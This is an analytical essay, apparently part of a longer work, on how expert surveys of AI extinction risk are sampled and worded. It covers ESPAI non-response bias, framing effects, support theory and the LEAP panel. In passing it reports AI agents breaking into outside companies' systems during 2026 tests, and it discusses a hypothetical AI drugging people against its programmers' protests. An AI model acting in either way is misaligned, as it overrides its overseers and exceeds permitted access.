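For the ESPAI, AI Impacts defines an expert as someone who has recently published at a leading AI conference or in a leading journal. The 1,321 researchers whose answers Kauk compared with those of language models all met this definition. Other pollsters have invited the staff of AI companies, people who work on AI safety, or anyone who has contributed to a paper on AI. These groups know different things and often hold different opinions, so the choice of whom to invite can change a poll's result.

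### Choosing the experts

Pollsters who use a list of conference authors can't pick people for their views. But the list includes a doctoral student who helped with one paper on image recognition, and leaves out an engineer who has spent ten years building safeguards for commercial software but never published. Loosemore presumably had people like the engineer in mind when he appealed to what real developers do, and most of them would never receive an invitation to the poll.

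Katja Grace, who leads the ESPAI, summarised the 2023 results in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, which she also posted on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site. One critic there doubted that so many people were all experts, let alone experts on the relevant subject. Another commenter replied that the organisers wanted to survey machine-learning researchers and had not meant "expert" to imply special knowledge of risk. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes its respondents as experts in AI research who may lack forecasting skill. Only 10.3% of them said they had given a great deal of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

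How much it matters who answers depends on the claim. Training language models helps someone predict how next year's models will behave in a test, but it helps less in judging the risk of extinction. Safety specialists have thought about that risk for much longer, though many of them were probably worried before they took up the subject.

### How the ESPAI recruits and questions people

For the 2023 round, the organisers collected about 21,800 names from papers published the year before at five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and in the journal JMLR. They found email addresses for 20,066 of these people, but 1,607 of the addresses didn't work. The 2,778 people who responded were 15% of those with working addresses, or about 13% of the original list.

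The organisers announced the survey in advance, then tested whether payment would raise the response rate. They offered $50 to a pilot group of 5% of the addresses and nothing to a second group of the same size. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers extended the offer to everyone. Most people received their invitation on 15 October 2023 and four reminders over the following eight days, and the survey closed on 24 October. The median respondent took about 16 minutes, so the payment worked out at nearly $190 an hour. Pay at that rate can attract people with no particular interest in the subject, who would mostly be missing from a survey that relied on interest alone.

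The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". It did not mention risk or extinction, so recipients would have found it hard to accept or decline because of their views on either. It included some of the organisers' names and affiliations and links to earlier rounds, from which a curious recipient could have worked out more about the survey.

To keep the questionnaire short, the survey software showed each person a random selection of the questions. Everyone was asked to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of machines that outperform humans at every task, from extremely good to extremely bad. Each person then received one of three questions about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. About half got the general version, and the rest got a version about losing control of AI or one with a 100-year limit. People answered 96% of the ordinary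 questions they saw, on average, according to the AI Impacts FAQ, which Grace wrote, though some critics took the smaller totals for the extinction questions to mean that many respondents had skipped them. Because the versions were assigned at random, the 1,321 people who answered the general one are a fair sample of the 2,778 respondents, but the respondents may not be a fair sample of the people invited.

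AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, reports that the organisers sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, a rate of 10%. They then removed people they had invited by mistake and analysed the remaining 1,580 responses. Since 23% of respondents had been invited by mistake, many non-respondents probably had been too. If the share was the same in both groups, the response rate among eligible researchers was still about 10%.

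The organisers of the 2024 round think their sample probably contains too few researchers from frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most advanced models, because these companies publish less and less at the six venues. This gap matters especially for claims about how AI systems will behave, because these researchers may have seen models that nobody outside has tested. It isn't obvious which way the gap biases the risk figures. In 2023, respondents from industry and academia gave the same median of 5%, but "industry" covers far more than a few frontier laboratories, and researchers who still publish may think differently from colleagues who don't.

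### The risk results for 2023 and 2024

The median answer to the general version of the extinction question rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The 2024 median matches the 10% that Aaron Scher mentioned to TVW.

Most people answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from one round number to the next when only a few people change their answers. About 47% of respondents to the three versions gave a probability of at least 10% in 2023, and 51% did in 2024. Because that share passed half, the median doubled. A newspaper could truthfully report either that researchers' typical estimate of the risk had doubled or that the share giving at least 10% had risen by about four percentage points, and the two reports would give readers very different impressions.

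High estimates were also common among people who were hopeful overall. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome (the questionnaire's example was human extinction). When asked in 2024 which developments deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, 83% of respondents chose the spread of false information, such as deepfakes. Fewer than half chose either of the two scenarios about powerful AI systems with the wrong goals, which come closest to the dopamine drip.

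Grace also counts it as a weakness of the survey that nobody knows how much of the probability respondents gave was for literal extinction. Some described other disasters in their written answers, and she suspects that the share for extinction is low.

### The dispute over non-response

Non-response bias arises when the people who answer a poll hold different views from those who do not. In the 2023 round, 85% of the researchers with working addresses did not answer, and critics have suggested that worried researchers were more willing to take part. In the EA Forum discussion, a commenter who defended the survey doubted that the response rate seriously undermined its conclusions, but added that anyone who thinks it does should not cite the survey at all.

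A low response rate does not by itself show bias. Grace points to an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26% and the expected rate for surveys with over 20,000 recipients was about 10%. The 2023 round did well by that standard, but many surveys with normal response rates are biased, so the comparison doesn't resolve the critics' concern. Grace addresses it more directly in her other replies, in the FAQ that AI Impacts published in October 2025.

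Of those who answered anything in the 2023 survey, 95% reached the end, so few sceptics can have given up when they reached the questions about extinction. Grace works through the worst case, in which the least concerned 5% left early and the least concerned 5% of the rest skipped the extinction question. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is 5%, the same as the reported median.

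Another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything. They saw at most three pages of questions, and only the third mentioned extinction. If all 492 would have given an extremely bad outcome a less than 5% chance, adding them would lower the share of respondents giving it at least 5% from 58% to 49%, just enough to bring the median below 5%. It is very unlikely that all of them were that sceptical, so their leaving probably had little effect.

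To learn about the people who never opened the survey, the organisers looked up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Women were 66% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, and people working in industry were 61% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as researchers in general, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. These gaps seem to have had little effect on the risk figures. Women were only about a tenth of either group, and the median estimates from industry and academia were the same. The median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was 10% among respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates and 5% among those who had studied in Europe or North America, so the overall estimates would probably have been slightly higher if more people in Asia had responded.

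These checks can detect a bias only if it correlates with a characteristic the organisers can look up. Suppose worried researchers were twice as likely to respond as unworried ones of the same sex, country, employer and seniority. The comparison would then show no difference between respondents and non-respondents, but the survey would still greatly exaggerate concern.

Grace's best reply is based on respondents who had hardly considered the subject. The organisers asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "a little" or "very little" had at most talked about it a few times, and probably didn't take the 15-minute survey to spread alarm. Their median for extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole group. People who had thought about it a lot gave a higher median, 9%, but removing them does not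 change the overall median.

This is good evidence that safety campaigners did not produce the 5%. It does not rule out that people answered because they find AI's future exciting. The invitation did not reveal the questions about risk, but it did mention AI progress. That topic may appeal more to researchers who expect machines to transform the world than to those who think the field is heading for a dead end. Researchers who expect transformation may also give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes, both good and bad, and they could be overrepresented even among respondents who had thought little about the subject.

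In 2024 the organisers gave non-respondents a link where they could explain why they had declined, but only twelve people out of tens of thousands used it. Two of them said they had declined partly to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as campaigns to slow AI down. These two would probably have given low estimates, so their refusal biases the survey upwards, but we can't infer from twelve volunteers how common such refusals are.

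A better test would bring in people who normally refuse. Grace suggests paying some respondents much more than $50 and estimating the effect. If the organisers chose the better-paid group at random and more of its members responded, the extra respondents would be people whom the ordinary payment had failed to persuade. Lower estimates from the better-paid group would then suggest that the ordinary survey exaggerates concern. Unlike the demographic comparison, this test would reveal a difference in opinion even among people with similar demographics.

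### How much bias would change the result

Without such a test, we can still calculate how strong the bias would have to be to overturn a given result. Call a researcher "concerned" if they would put the risk of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more, and let t be the true share of concerned researchers among everyone eligible. Suppose concerned researchers are r times as likely to respond as the rest. The share of concerned people among the respondents will then be

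s = rt / (rt + 1 − t)

and solving for the true share gives

t = s / (s + r(1 − s))

In the 2024 round, s was 51%.

| How many times as likely concerned researchers are to respond (r) | True share of concerned researchers (t) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68% |
| 1 | 51% |
| 1.5 | 41% |
| 2 | 34% |
| 3 | 26% |

With an overall response rate of 10%, if concerned researchers were twice as likely to respond as others, about 15% of them responded and 7.5% of the others. A ratio of 3 means about 20% and 7%. Such large gaps would be surprising when the invitation didn't mention risk, especially as many of the "concerned" are optimists who give a bad outcome a 10% chance. A ratio of 1.5 is easier to believe. In 2023, people from industry were about 1.6 times as common among non-respondents as among respondents, though the invitation wasn't meant to put them off. Concerned researchers could also have been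 less willing than others to help a survey about AI progress, in which case the ESPAI would understate concern.

The median is much more sensitive to who responds than it appears from the table. Only 51% of respondents gave 10% or more, so the true median falls below 10% once r exceeds 51/49, or about 1.04. The 2023 median for extremely bad outcomes is a little less sensitive, since 58% of respondents gave at least 5%. It falls below 5% once people with such estimates are about 1.4 times as likely to respond as everyone else. If nobody had changed their mind between the two rounds but the ratio had grown by about a fifth, the share of concerned respondents would still have risen by about as much as it did.

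The weaker claim that more than a tenth of these researchers put the risk at 10% or more is very hard to overturn, because it would be false only if concerned researchers were over nine times as likely to respond as the rest. Even readers with considerable doubts about the sample can therefore rely on the ESPAI to judge whether worry about AI is confined to a tiny fringe of the field, though not to judge whether the typical researcher's estimate is nearer 3% or 10%.

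All of this assumes some limit on r. Without an assumption about the non-respondents, the 2024 result is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 5%, if none of them were concerned, to about 95%, if all of them were.

### Samples drawn in other ways

Several other groups have answered similar questions, with much higher results.

| Group | When | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors at six AI venues | October 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
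| Authors at the same venues | December 2024 | The same | 10% |
| People attending a summit on existential risk | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| Audience at a Harvard event | At least two years after the 2023 survey | Extinction or severe disempowerment, in an adapted question | In the 40–60% band |

The third group were attending the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and the study of existential risk. Fifty-nine of them allowed the organisers to publish their answers, and their mean answer was 34%. Their question had a deadline of 2100 and the ESPAI's general question had none, so the wording should have made their answers lower than the ESPAI's. AI had also advanced quickly since the later ESPAI round, over a year earlier, which may explain some of the gap. But the most likely reason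 for most of it is that people who attend a meeting about existential risk tend to think the risk is high.

Before a public event about existential risk from AI, the Harvard audience answered a question adapted from the ESPAI. The mean answer was 50.5%, compared with the ESPAI's median of 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the difference to several likely causes. The audience was self-selected and came from a different population. The question had an added parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded", and people chose a range instead of typing a number. More than two years of AI progress had also passed. Nobody can say how much each difference contributed. The audience was not a sample of AI experts, and its answers mainly show how much a result can change when the people who attend are those worried about the subject.

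Cybernews used a looser definition of an expert in its October 2026 poll than the ESPAI does. Its 103 respondents had published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, and preprints, which have not been peer reviewed, also counted. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to an AI-caused catastrophe this century. In the 2023 ESPAI, a similar share, 41%, gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or disempowerment within 100 years. But a catastrophe can fall far short of extinction, so the similar figures don't show that the two groups were equally worried.

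Nearly 40% of the Cybernews respondents wanted to slow development of the most powerful models, and another 15.7% wanted a temporary halt. Sandle's "more than half" in favour of slowing or stopping probably combines these two groups rather than reporting a second survey. In the 2024 ESPAI, only 34% preferred slower progress, and the same share preferred faster. Opinion may have shifted in the 22 months between the polls, particularly after AI agents broke into outside companies' systems during tests in 2026. But the ESPAI asked a different question, which was what speed would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, while Cybernews asked about policy for the most powerful models. Cybernews also had only 103 respondents, so its margin of error would be about ten percentage points even if it had chosen them at random.

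In a larger survey than any of these, researchers at University College London asked over 4,000 computer scientists in more than 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). Only 3% named existential risk, according to Portfolio. This is compatible with the ESPAI's results, since a person can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about disinformation, which they regard as nearly certain. Grace considers the London survey's methods weaker than her own because its response rate was 4% and the researchers apparently excluded 20% of completed questionnaires. Her 2024 round later excluded a slightly larger share of its responses, although these came from people who should not have been invited.

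The ESPAI probably reaches laboratory staff less well than any other group. Palisade Research, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, filmed interviews with 22 current and former employees of AI companies. It has so far published 12, with people who have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about one half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high.

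Palisade says its sample is not representative, according to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, SMARTmania's Czech report on the series. Palisade's staff approached people through their own contacts. Most of those who agreed had something they wanted to say, and members of safety teams were overrepresented. An engineer who thinks the danger is exaggerated was unlikely to be invited and had little reason to accept. The interviews are valuable as testimony that some people with inside knowledge are very worried, and they let viewers hear why, but they can't show how common that worry is among their colleagues.

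The individual estimates are also hard to combine. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that Irving gave no deadline for his 50% estimate. It also cites a reported estimate of 70% from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, which covers only the next three years and assumes no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Someone who expects governments to act could accept Williams's figure and still think extinction is unlikely.

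## How wording changes the answer

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a question's wording or format rather than its substance. To measure one, pollsters randomly split respondents into groups and give each group a different wording. The groups should hold much the same views on average, so a large difference between their answers must come from the questionnaire. The ESPAI's organisers do this routinely, and some of the differences they have found are very large.

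### Every task or every occupation

The organisers asked some respondents when the world would have high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked others when the world would reach Full Automation of Labor (FAOL), the point when every occupation is fully automatable. An occupation counted as fully automatable "when unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". The organisers told both groups to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to think about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

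Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and read off the year in which the average reached 50%. The table adds the 2024 dates, which Portfolio reports.

| ESPAI round | 50% date for every task (HLMI) | 50% date for every occupation (FAOL) | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
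| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

If machines can do every task in a surgeon's job better and more cheaply than the surgeon, it is hard to see what remains of the occupation. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether respondents in 2023 really expected people to have AI that could do everything better and then leave it unused for several generations. Probably very few did. The questions about tasks and occupations went to different people, so nobody had to reconcile the dates.

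Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but they suggest some possible explanations. They told only the HLMI group to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption, so the FAOL group may have allowed for wars or bans. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks, or they may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, despite instructions not to. If so, the two groups were partly answering different questions, and the gap is not purely a framing effect.

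Before the FAOL group gave a date for all occupations, they gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an existing occupation that they thought would be among the last to be automated. They most often named computer and mathematical jobs, a category that includes their own. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for automating all jobs. The organisers could test this by asking a random half of the group the FAOL question first.

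A second framing effect appears within the HLMI question itself. The organisers asked half the respondents how likely HLMI was by certain future years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. They asked the other half when HLMI would become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. In 2023 the first group's answers put the 50% point 34 years away, and the second group's put it 17 years away. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight to produce the published date of 2047.

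These problems affect trends less than they affect dates. Almost all the questions stay the same between rounds, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so a bias in the wording should affect each round in roughly the same way. Both dates in the table moved earlier each time. Even the slower format gave 34 years in 2023, less than the 37 years from both formats combined in 2022. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the 2024 results as "sooner than we thought", which is right on either definition, but a claim that researchers expect machines to outperform them by the 2040s is right on only one.

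### Percentages and odds

Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect in an experiment they published in 2023. When they asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When they asked for it as "1 in X", after giving examples of unlikely events such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a forum post from November 2025, points out that the first figure is 750,000 times the second. The respondents were college-educated members of the public, not AI researchers, and the question covered extinction from any cause.

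Taken literally, the lower answer makes the end of humanity fifty times less likely than one person's death by lightning, but that doesn't make the higher answer right. On a scale from 0 to 100, a person who thinks something is unlikely but possible may choose 5 because it is a small number. After reading about lightning, the same person may give odds of one in millions because they infer from the examples that the organisers expect such an answer. The second version changed both the format and the context, so the comparison cannot show which mattered more.

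In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace gives several reasons for doubting that this undermines the ESPAI. A researcher whose real estimate was 0.0001%, and who felt obliged to enter a whole number, would naturally choose 0% or 1%, so it is hard to see why they would answer 5%. Many respondents also gave much higher figures, and if 5% really meant something below 1%, we would have to decide what 10% and 50% meant. It would be strange if many researchers sincerely believed in risks above 10% but hardly any in risks of about 5%.

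These are good arguments against the idea that researchers are rounding up tiny probabilities, but weaker ones against the idea that many researchers have no settled probability and produce one to fit the scale. The members of the public in the experiment could also have answered 0% or 1%, and their median answer was still 5%.

Grace has better arguments. She knows of only one experiment that has found this extreme and surprising effect. It may not occur among people with a highly quantitative education, and even if it did, someone would have to show that the lower answers were more reliable. She also thinks that if reminders about rare events reliably and permanently lowered people's estimates, those who had thought longest about AI risk would give much lower figures, because they would have come across such reminders. In the ESPAI, their estimates are similar to other respondents' or somewhat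 higher. This is good evidence that reflection doesn't usually reduce a 5% estimate to one in millions, although people who already worry about AI are more likely to think about it at length.

One of the panel report's authors replied to the forum post, arguing that measuring very low probabilities is a special problem and that the critic had confused it with framing in general. That seems fair, because a new format is unlikely to change the answer to "Will this model pass the test next year?" by a factor of 750,000. But the problem does arise when the question is about the risk of extinction. A good test would be to ask a random half of the next ESPAI's respondents for odds. A median of 1 in 20 would vindicate Grace. If the median were 1 in a million, the percentages would show little more than that researchers do not regard the risk as zero.

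### Extinction or something similar

The ESPAI's best-known result is respondents' estimate of the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which combines two different outcomes. The dopamine drip scenario would count as disempowerment because everyone is alive, and possibly happy, but nobody ever decides anything again. One researcher might think this quite likely and extinction almost impossible, while another might expect AI to kill everyone and find the drip absurd. Both could sensibly answer 10%, even though they disagree about how the AI would behave.

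Many journalists dropped the second half. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes a wave of headlines in January 2024 about a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* also adds, in its first sentence, that AI would become "uncontrollable". The organisers asked some respondents about losing control of AI, but the median answer to that version was different.

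| What respondents estimated in 2023 | Median |
|---|---|
| Chance that future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
| Chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% |
| Chance that future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% |
| Chance that the long-run effect of machines better than people at every task is extremely bad, for example human extinction | 5% |

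The second and third outcomes are special cases of the first, so neither can be more probable than the first. The higher figure for loss of control would therefore be incoherent if one person had given all the answers. It is also less dramatic than it looks, because only about 51% of the respondents asked about loss of control gave at least 10%.

Grace concludes from the variants only that the group's median for the broad outcome is at least 5% whichever wording we prefer, because researchers who put the chance at 5% or more within a century should put it at least as high with no deadline. This holds if we accept percentages as the format, but we can't infer anything from it about extinction alone. Grace warns that using "extinction" as shorthand for the broad outcome may mislead more than people expect, because the word may bring to mind different causes from "permanent and severe human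 disempowerment".

An accurate report of the 2023 result would be that half of the researchers who answered gave at least a 5% chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, with no deadline. This is too long for a headline, but "extinction or lasting loss of power" would fit. "Researchers say there is a 5% chance" is also misleading, because it presents the median of a wide range of answers as a shared opinion. For 2024, a reporter could add that about a quarter of researchers gave 25% or more. Portfolio takes this figure from the 1,489 combined answers to the three extinction questions. SMARTmania reports the mean and median of those pooled answers as if they came from a single question, but it does mention both extinction and loss of power.

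Some polls define catastrophe more broadly than others. In the MIT study that found a 10% chance of catastrophe without further safeguards, the definition covered a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, it also covered civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. An expert could therefore predict a catastrophe in which nobody died or lost money.

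### Naming the parts

Lists also affect how probable people think something is. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has some support, s, which is the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of A, when the alternative is B, is

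P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose A consists of two separate parts, A₁ and A₂. According to the theory,

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

The first inequality means that naming the parts tends to raise the support for the whole, because people think of possibilities they would otherwise overlook. The second means that asking about each part separately and adding up the answers tends to raise the total further.

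In one of their experiments, students estimated the probability that a death in the United States was due to various causes. The average estimate for natural causes was 58%, but when students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the averages added up to 73%. The estimate for unnatural causes also rose, from 32% to 53%, when students judged accidents, homicides and other unnatural causes separately. Over nine in ten American deaths are natural, so naming the parts made the first estimate more accurate and the second much less accurate. We can't assume that either a short or a detailed description is free of bias.

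A made-up example shows how much wording could change an expert's answer about AI, even if the expert learns nothing new. Suppose an expert gives "AI causes a catastrophe" a support of 1 and the alternative a support of 19, and so answers 5%. If the pollster divides the catastrophe into misuse by terrorists, loss of control, and infrastructure failures, and the combined support rises to 2.4, the answer becomes 2.4 / 21.4, or about 11%. If the pollster instead divides the alternative into regulation, technical safeguards, and slower progress, and its support doubles to 38, the answer becomes 1 / 39, or about 2.6%.

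Support theory may explain several of the ESPAI's results. The loss-of-control version describes a particular route to disaster, and it had the highest median. The question on long-run effects listed good outcomes alongside bad ones, and only 38% of respondents gave the worst outcome a probability of 10% or more, the lowest share for any of the four questions. Asking about surgeons and truck drivers before asking about all occupations may likewise have reminded respondents of the many ways automation could still be incomplete. But these questions differ in other ways too, and the difference for loss of control is small enough that it could be due to chance.

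The effect is more likely to appear in the MIT study, whose experts rated 24 categories of risk. According to IDM, they judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. If the categories were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. But one cyberattack could belong to several categories, so they are not independent and the correct total is probably lower. Support theory predicts that the same experts would have given a much lower probability than their separate answers imply if the organisers had asked only whether AI would cause any catastrophe by 2030.

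The effect also matters for claims about behaviour. A pollster who describes the dopamine drip scenario step by step, including the programmers' instruction, the AI's reasoning and the programmers' protests, may get a higher estimate than one who asks whether an AI might misapply an instruction with terrible results. But the scenario is one case of that broader event, so it can't be more likely.

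### Open questions

When a poll question offers no answers to choose from, respondents must rely on whatever comes to mind. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London survey that included an open question asking for only one worry. In June and July 2024 the researchers wrote to 99,516 AI preprint authors, and they analysed 4,260 completed questionnaires. They sorted the 3,718 replies to the open question by hand into 51 categories, allowing up to three per reply.

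Existential risk accounted for 3.4%. O'Donovan and colleagues take this as a corrective to the focus on long-term, speculative risks in AI safety, and as a sign that researchers tend to regard AI as a normal technology. They also criticise the ESPAI for asking respondents for the probability of extinction or disempowerment. They think the question treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and conceals how uncertain and varied their opinions are.

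The 3% is the share of the 3,718 respondents who were most worried about extinction or disempowerment, while the ESPAI's 10% is a probability of that outcome. The two figures are compatible because every respondent could give the outcome a 10% chance even if 97% of them worried more about something else.

Researchers are much less likely to name a worry unprompted than to endorse it when they see it on a list. In the 2024 ESPAI, 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, but misinformation accounted for only 8.8% of the open answers in the London survey. It was also among the three harms that researchers chose most often from a list elsewhere in the London questionnaire, so the low figure doesn't mean they were unconcerned. For powerful AI with badly set goals, the ESPAI figure was 46%, while existential risk made up 3.4% of the open answers in London.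 Percentages fall sharply when each person can name only one worry, and even the most common open answer, malicious use, reached just 10.6%.

The boundaries between categories matter too. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation lists 4.0% of replies under alignment and control and 1.0% under disempowerment. The disempowerment category includes a reply about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI grows more capable, although this resembles one half of the ESPAI's compound outcome. Adding the three categories gives at most 8.4%, or less if some replies belonged to more than one. That would still be a small minority, but it would be close to the share for misinformation and above the 7.1% for jobs.

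A more serious objection to reconciling the two surveys is that someone who really believed AI had a 10% chance of ending or permanently subjugating humanity might be expected to worry about little else. If so, the open answers suggest that many researchers don't take their own probabilities very seriously. This may be partly right, but worry also depends on how near a danger seems and whether a person can do anything about it. The ESPAI's general question has no deadline, and plenty of people worry more about next month's rent than about the disease most likely to kill them. The open answers do show that existential risk is not the first concern that comes to mind for most researchers, which a direct question about extinction could not have shown.

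### Predicting the panel's vote

Some pollsters ask experts to predict other experts' answers. In its first survey, LEAP described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI could handle roughly half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person about eight hours. In the rapid one, it could outcompete any human software engineer and write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. The organisers asked experts "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for the general level of progress. The experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute initially reported as a 23% chance of the scenario happening.

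The forum post objected that a share of votes is not a probability. A forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. The same confusion could distort the panel's results. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 10%, or 17%. Reporting that as the expert's probability would overstate it by more than half. If the expert gave rapid progress a 60% chance instead, the expected share would be 52%, which would understate the probability.

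The post also compares the item to asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted. The volcanologists would all agree, so the share would be either 0% or 100%. If organisers penalise the square of each forecaster's error, as LEAP's did, someone who thinks an eruption 51% likely does best to answer 51%, the probability-weighted average of those shares, rather than 100% as the post claims. A predicted share therefore equals a probability when the voters are sure to agree and to be right. But panelists are much less likely to agree on whether AI progress has been "rapid" than volcanologists are on whether a volcano has erupted, and few respondents will have worked out the best answer under the scoring rule. At least one later admitted that he had given his own probability by mistake.

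The organisers had a good reason for the design. Even if people disagree in 2030 about which scenario came closest, the organisers can score the forecasts by counting the panel's votes. After the criticism, they changed the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario, and they corrected the announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, in the same way. The new wording matches the question, but it doesn't show how many respondents had answered a different question.

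The post's author originally objected that even the slow scenario assumed a great deal of progress, and thought that offering nothing slower could push respondents towards higher expectations. The report's author replied that "best match" also covers slower worlds, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. We would need a second version of the question with different scenarios to learn whether the choice of scenarios affected the answers. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists for timelines for a rapid scenario, which is at least a question about the world rather than about a future vote.

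### Reading the questionnaire

Suppose two newspapers poll the same thousand engineers about the dopamine drip scenario. One asks, "Could an AI built to make people happy ever decide to drug them?" The other asks, "Would an AI that needs its programmers' approval drug people against their wishes?" Large majorities could answer yes to the first and no to the second without contradicting themselves, because a yes to the first means only that the drugging is possible, while the second question is worded as if the safeguard works. Loosemore could then cite the second poll, and his opponents could cite the first.

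A reader using such a result should therefore start with the full question, including its definitions and any instructions. If the outcome joins two possibilities with "or", the figure may mostly reflect the one that the headline left out. A probability without a deadline is hard to compare with anything else, and a condition such as "needs its programmers' approval" may require respondents to assume the point in dispute. The preceding questions are also worth checking, as is whether respondents could say that they didn't know.

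The published figure should also be the same kind of quantity as the answers. A share of researchers, a probability and a predicted share of votes can all appear as "10%". If the pollsters tried several wordings, the range of results is a better guide than the headline figure. If they tried only one, the margin of error covers chance differences between samples but not the effect of the wording, which shifted the answer to the occupations question by half a century. If they haven't published the questionnaire, the result can't help anyone choose between two accounts of how an AI would behave.

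## How well practitioners predict AI results

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) argues that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues to what will happen next, and the expert must have had a good opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. The two psychologists had expected to disagree, because Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career running experiments in which people's intuitions proved faulty, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under time pressure.

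Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some can detect a dangerous infection before blood tests come back positive, using signs they struggle to describe. Stock pickers don't meet the first condition, because share prices already reflect any useful public information. People who make long-term political forecasts don't meet it either. When Philip Tetlock tested such forecasts, experienced experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Feedback can also be quick but misleading. One early twentieth-century doctor often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid, and felt their tongues to confirm it. The patients did fall ill, but he was infecting them himself because he never washed his hands.

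Most professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail, and auditors who are good at checking accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting fraud. Professionals often don't know the limits of their own skill. Their confidence is a poor guide because it depends largely on how consistent the available information is, and weak evidence can be very consistent. A pollster therefore learns little by asking experts how sure they are.

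A machine-learning engineer's daily work meets both conditions fairly well. An engineer can run tests after changing a program and see within minutes whether it still works, or adjust a training run and see within hours or days whether the model's errors are falling. Forecasting future systems offers much less practice. A five-year forecast takes five years to check, by which time the engineer is working with quite different models, and nobody has had any practice with a superintelligence.

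Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, but experts can also reason their way to a conclusion about something unfamiliar. Such a conclusion is only as good as the argument behind it, and a tick-box poll doesn't record the argument. The median respondent to the 2023 ESPAI took about 16 minutes to complete the whole questionnaire, so many of the answers were probably closer to intuition than to careful reasoning.

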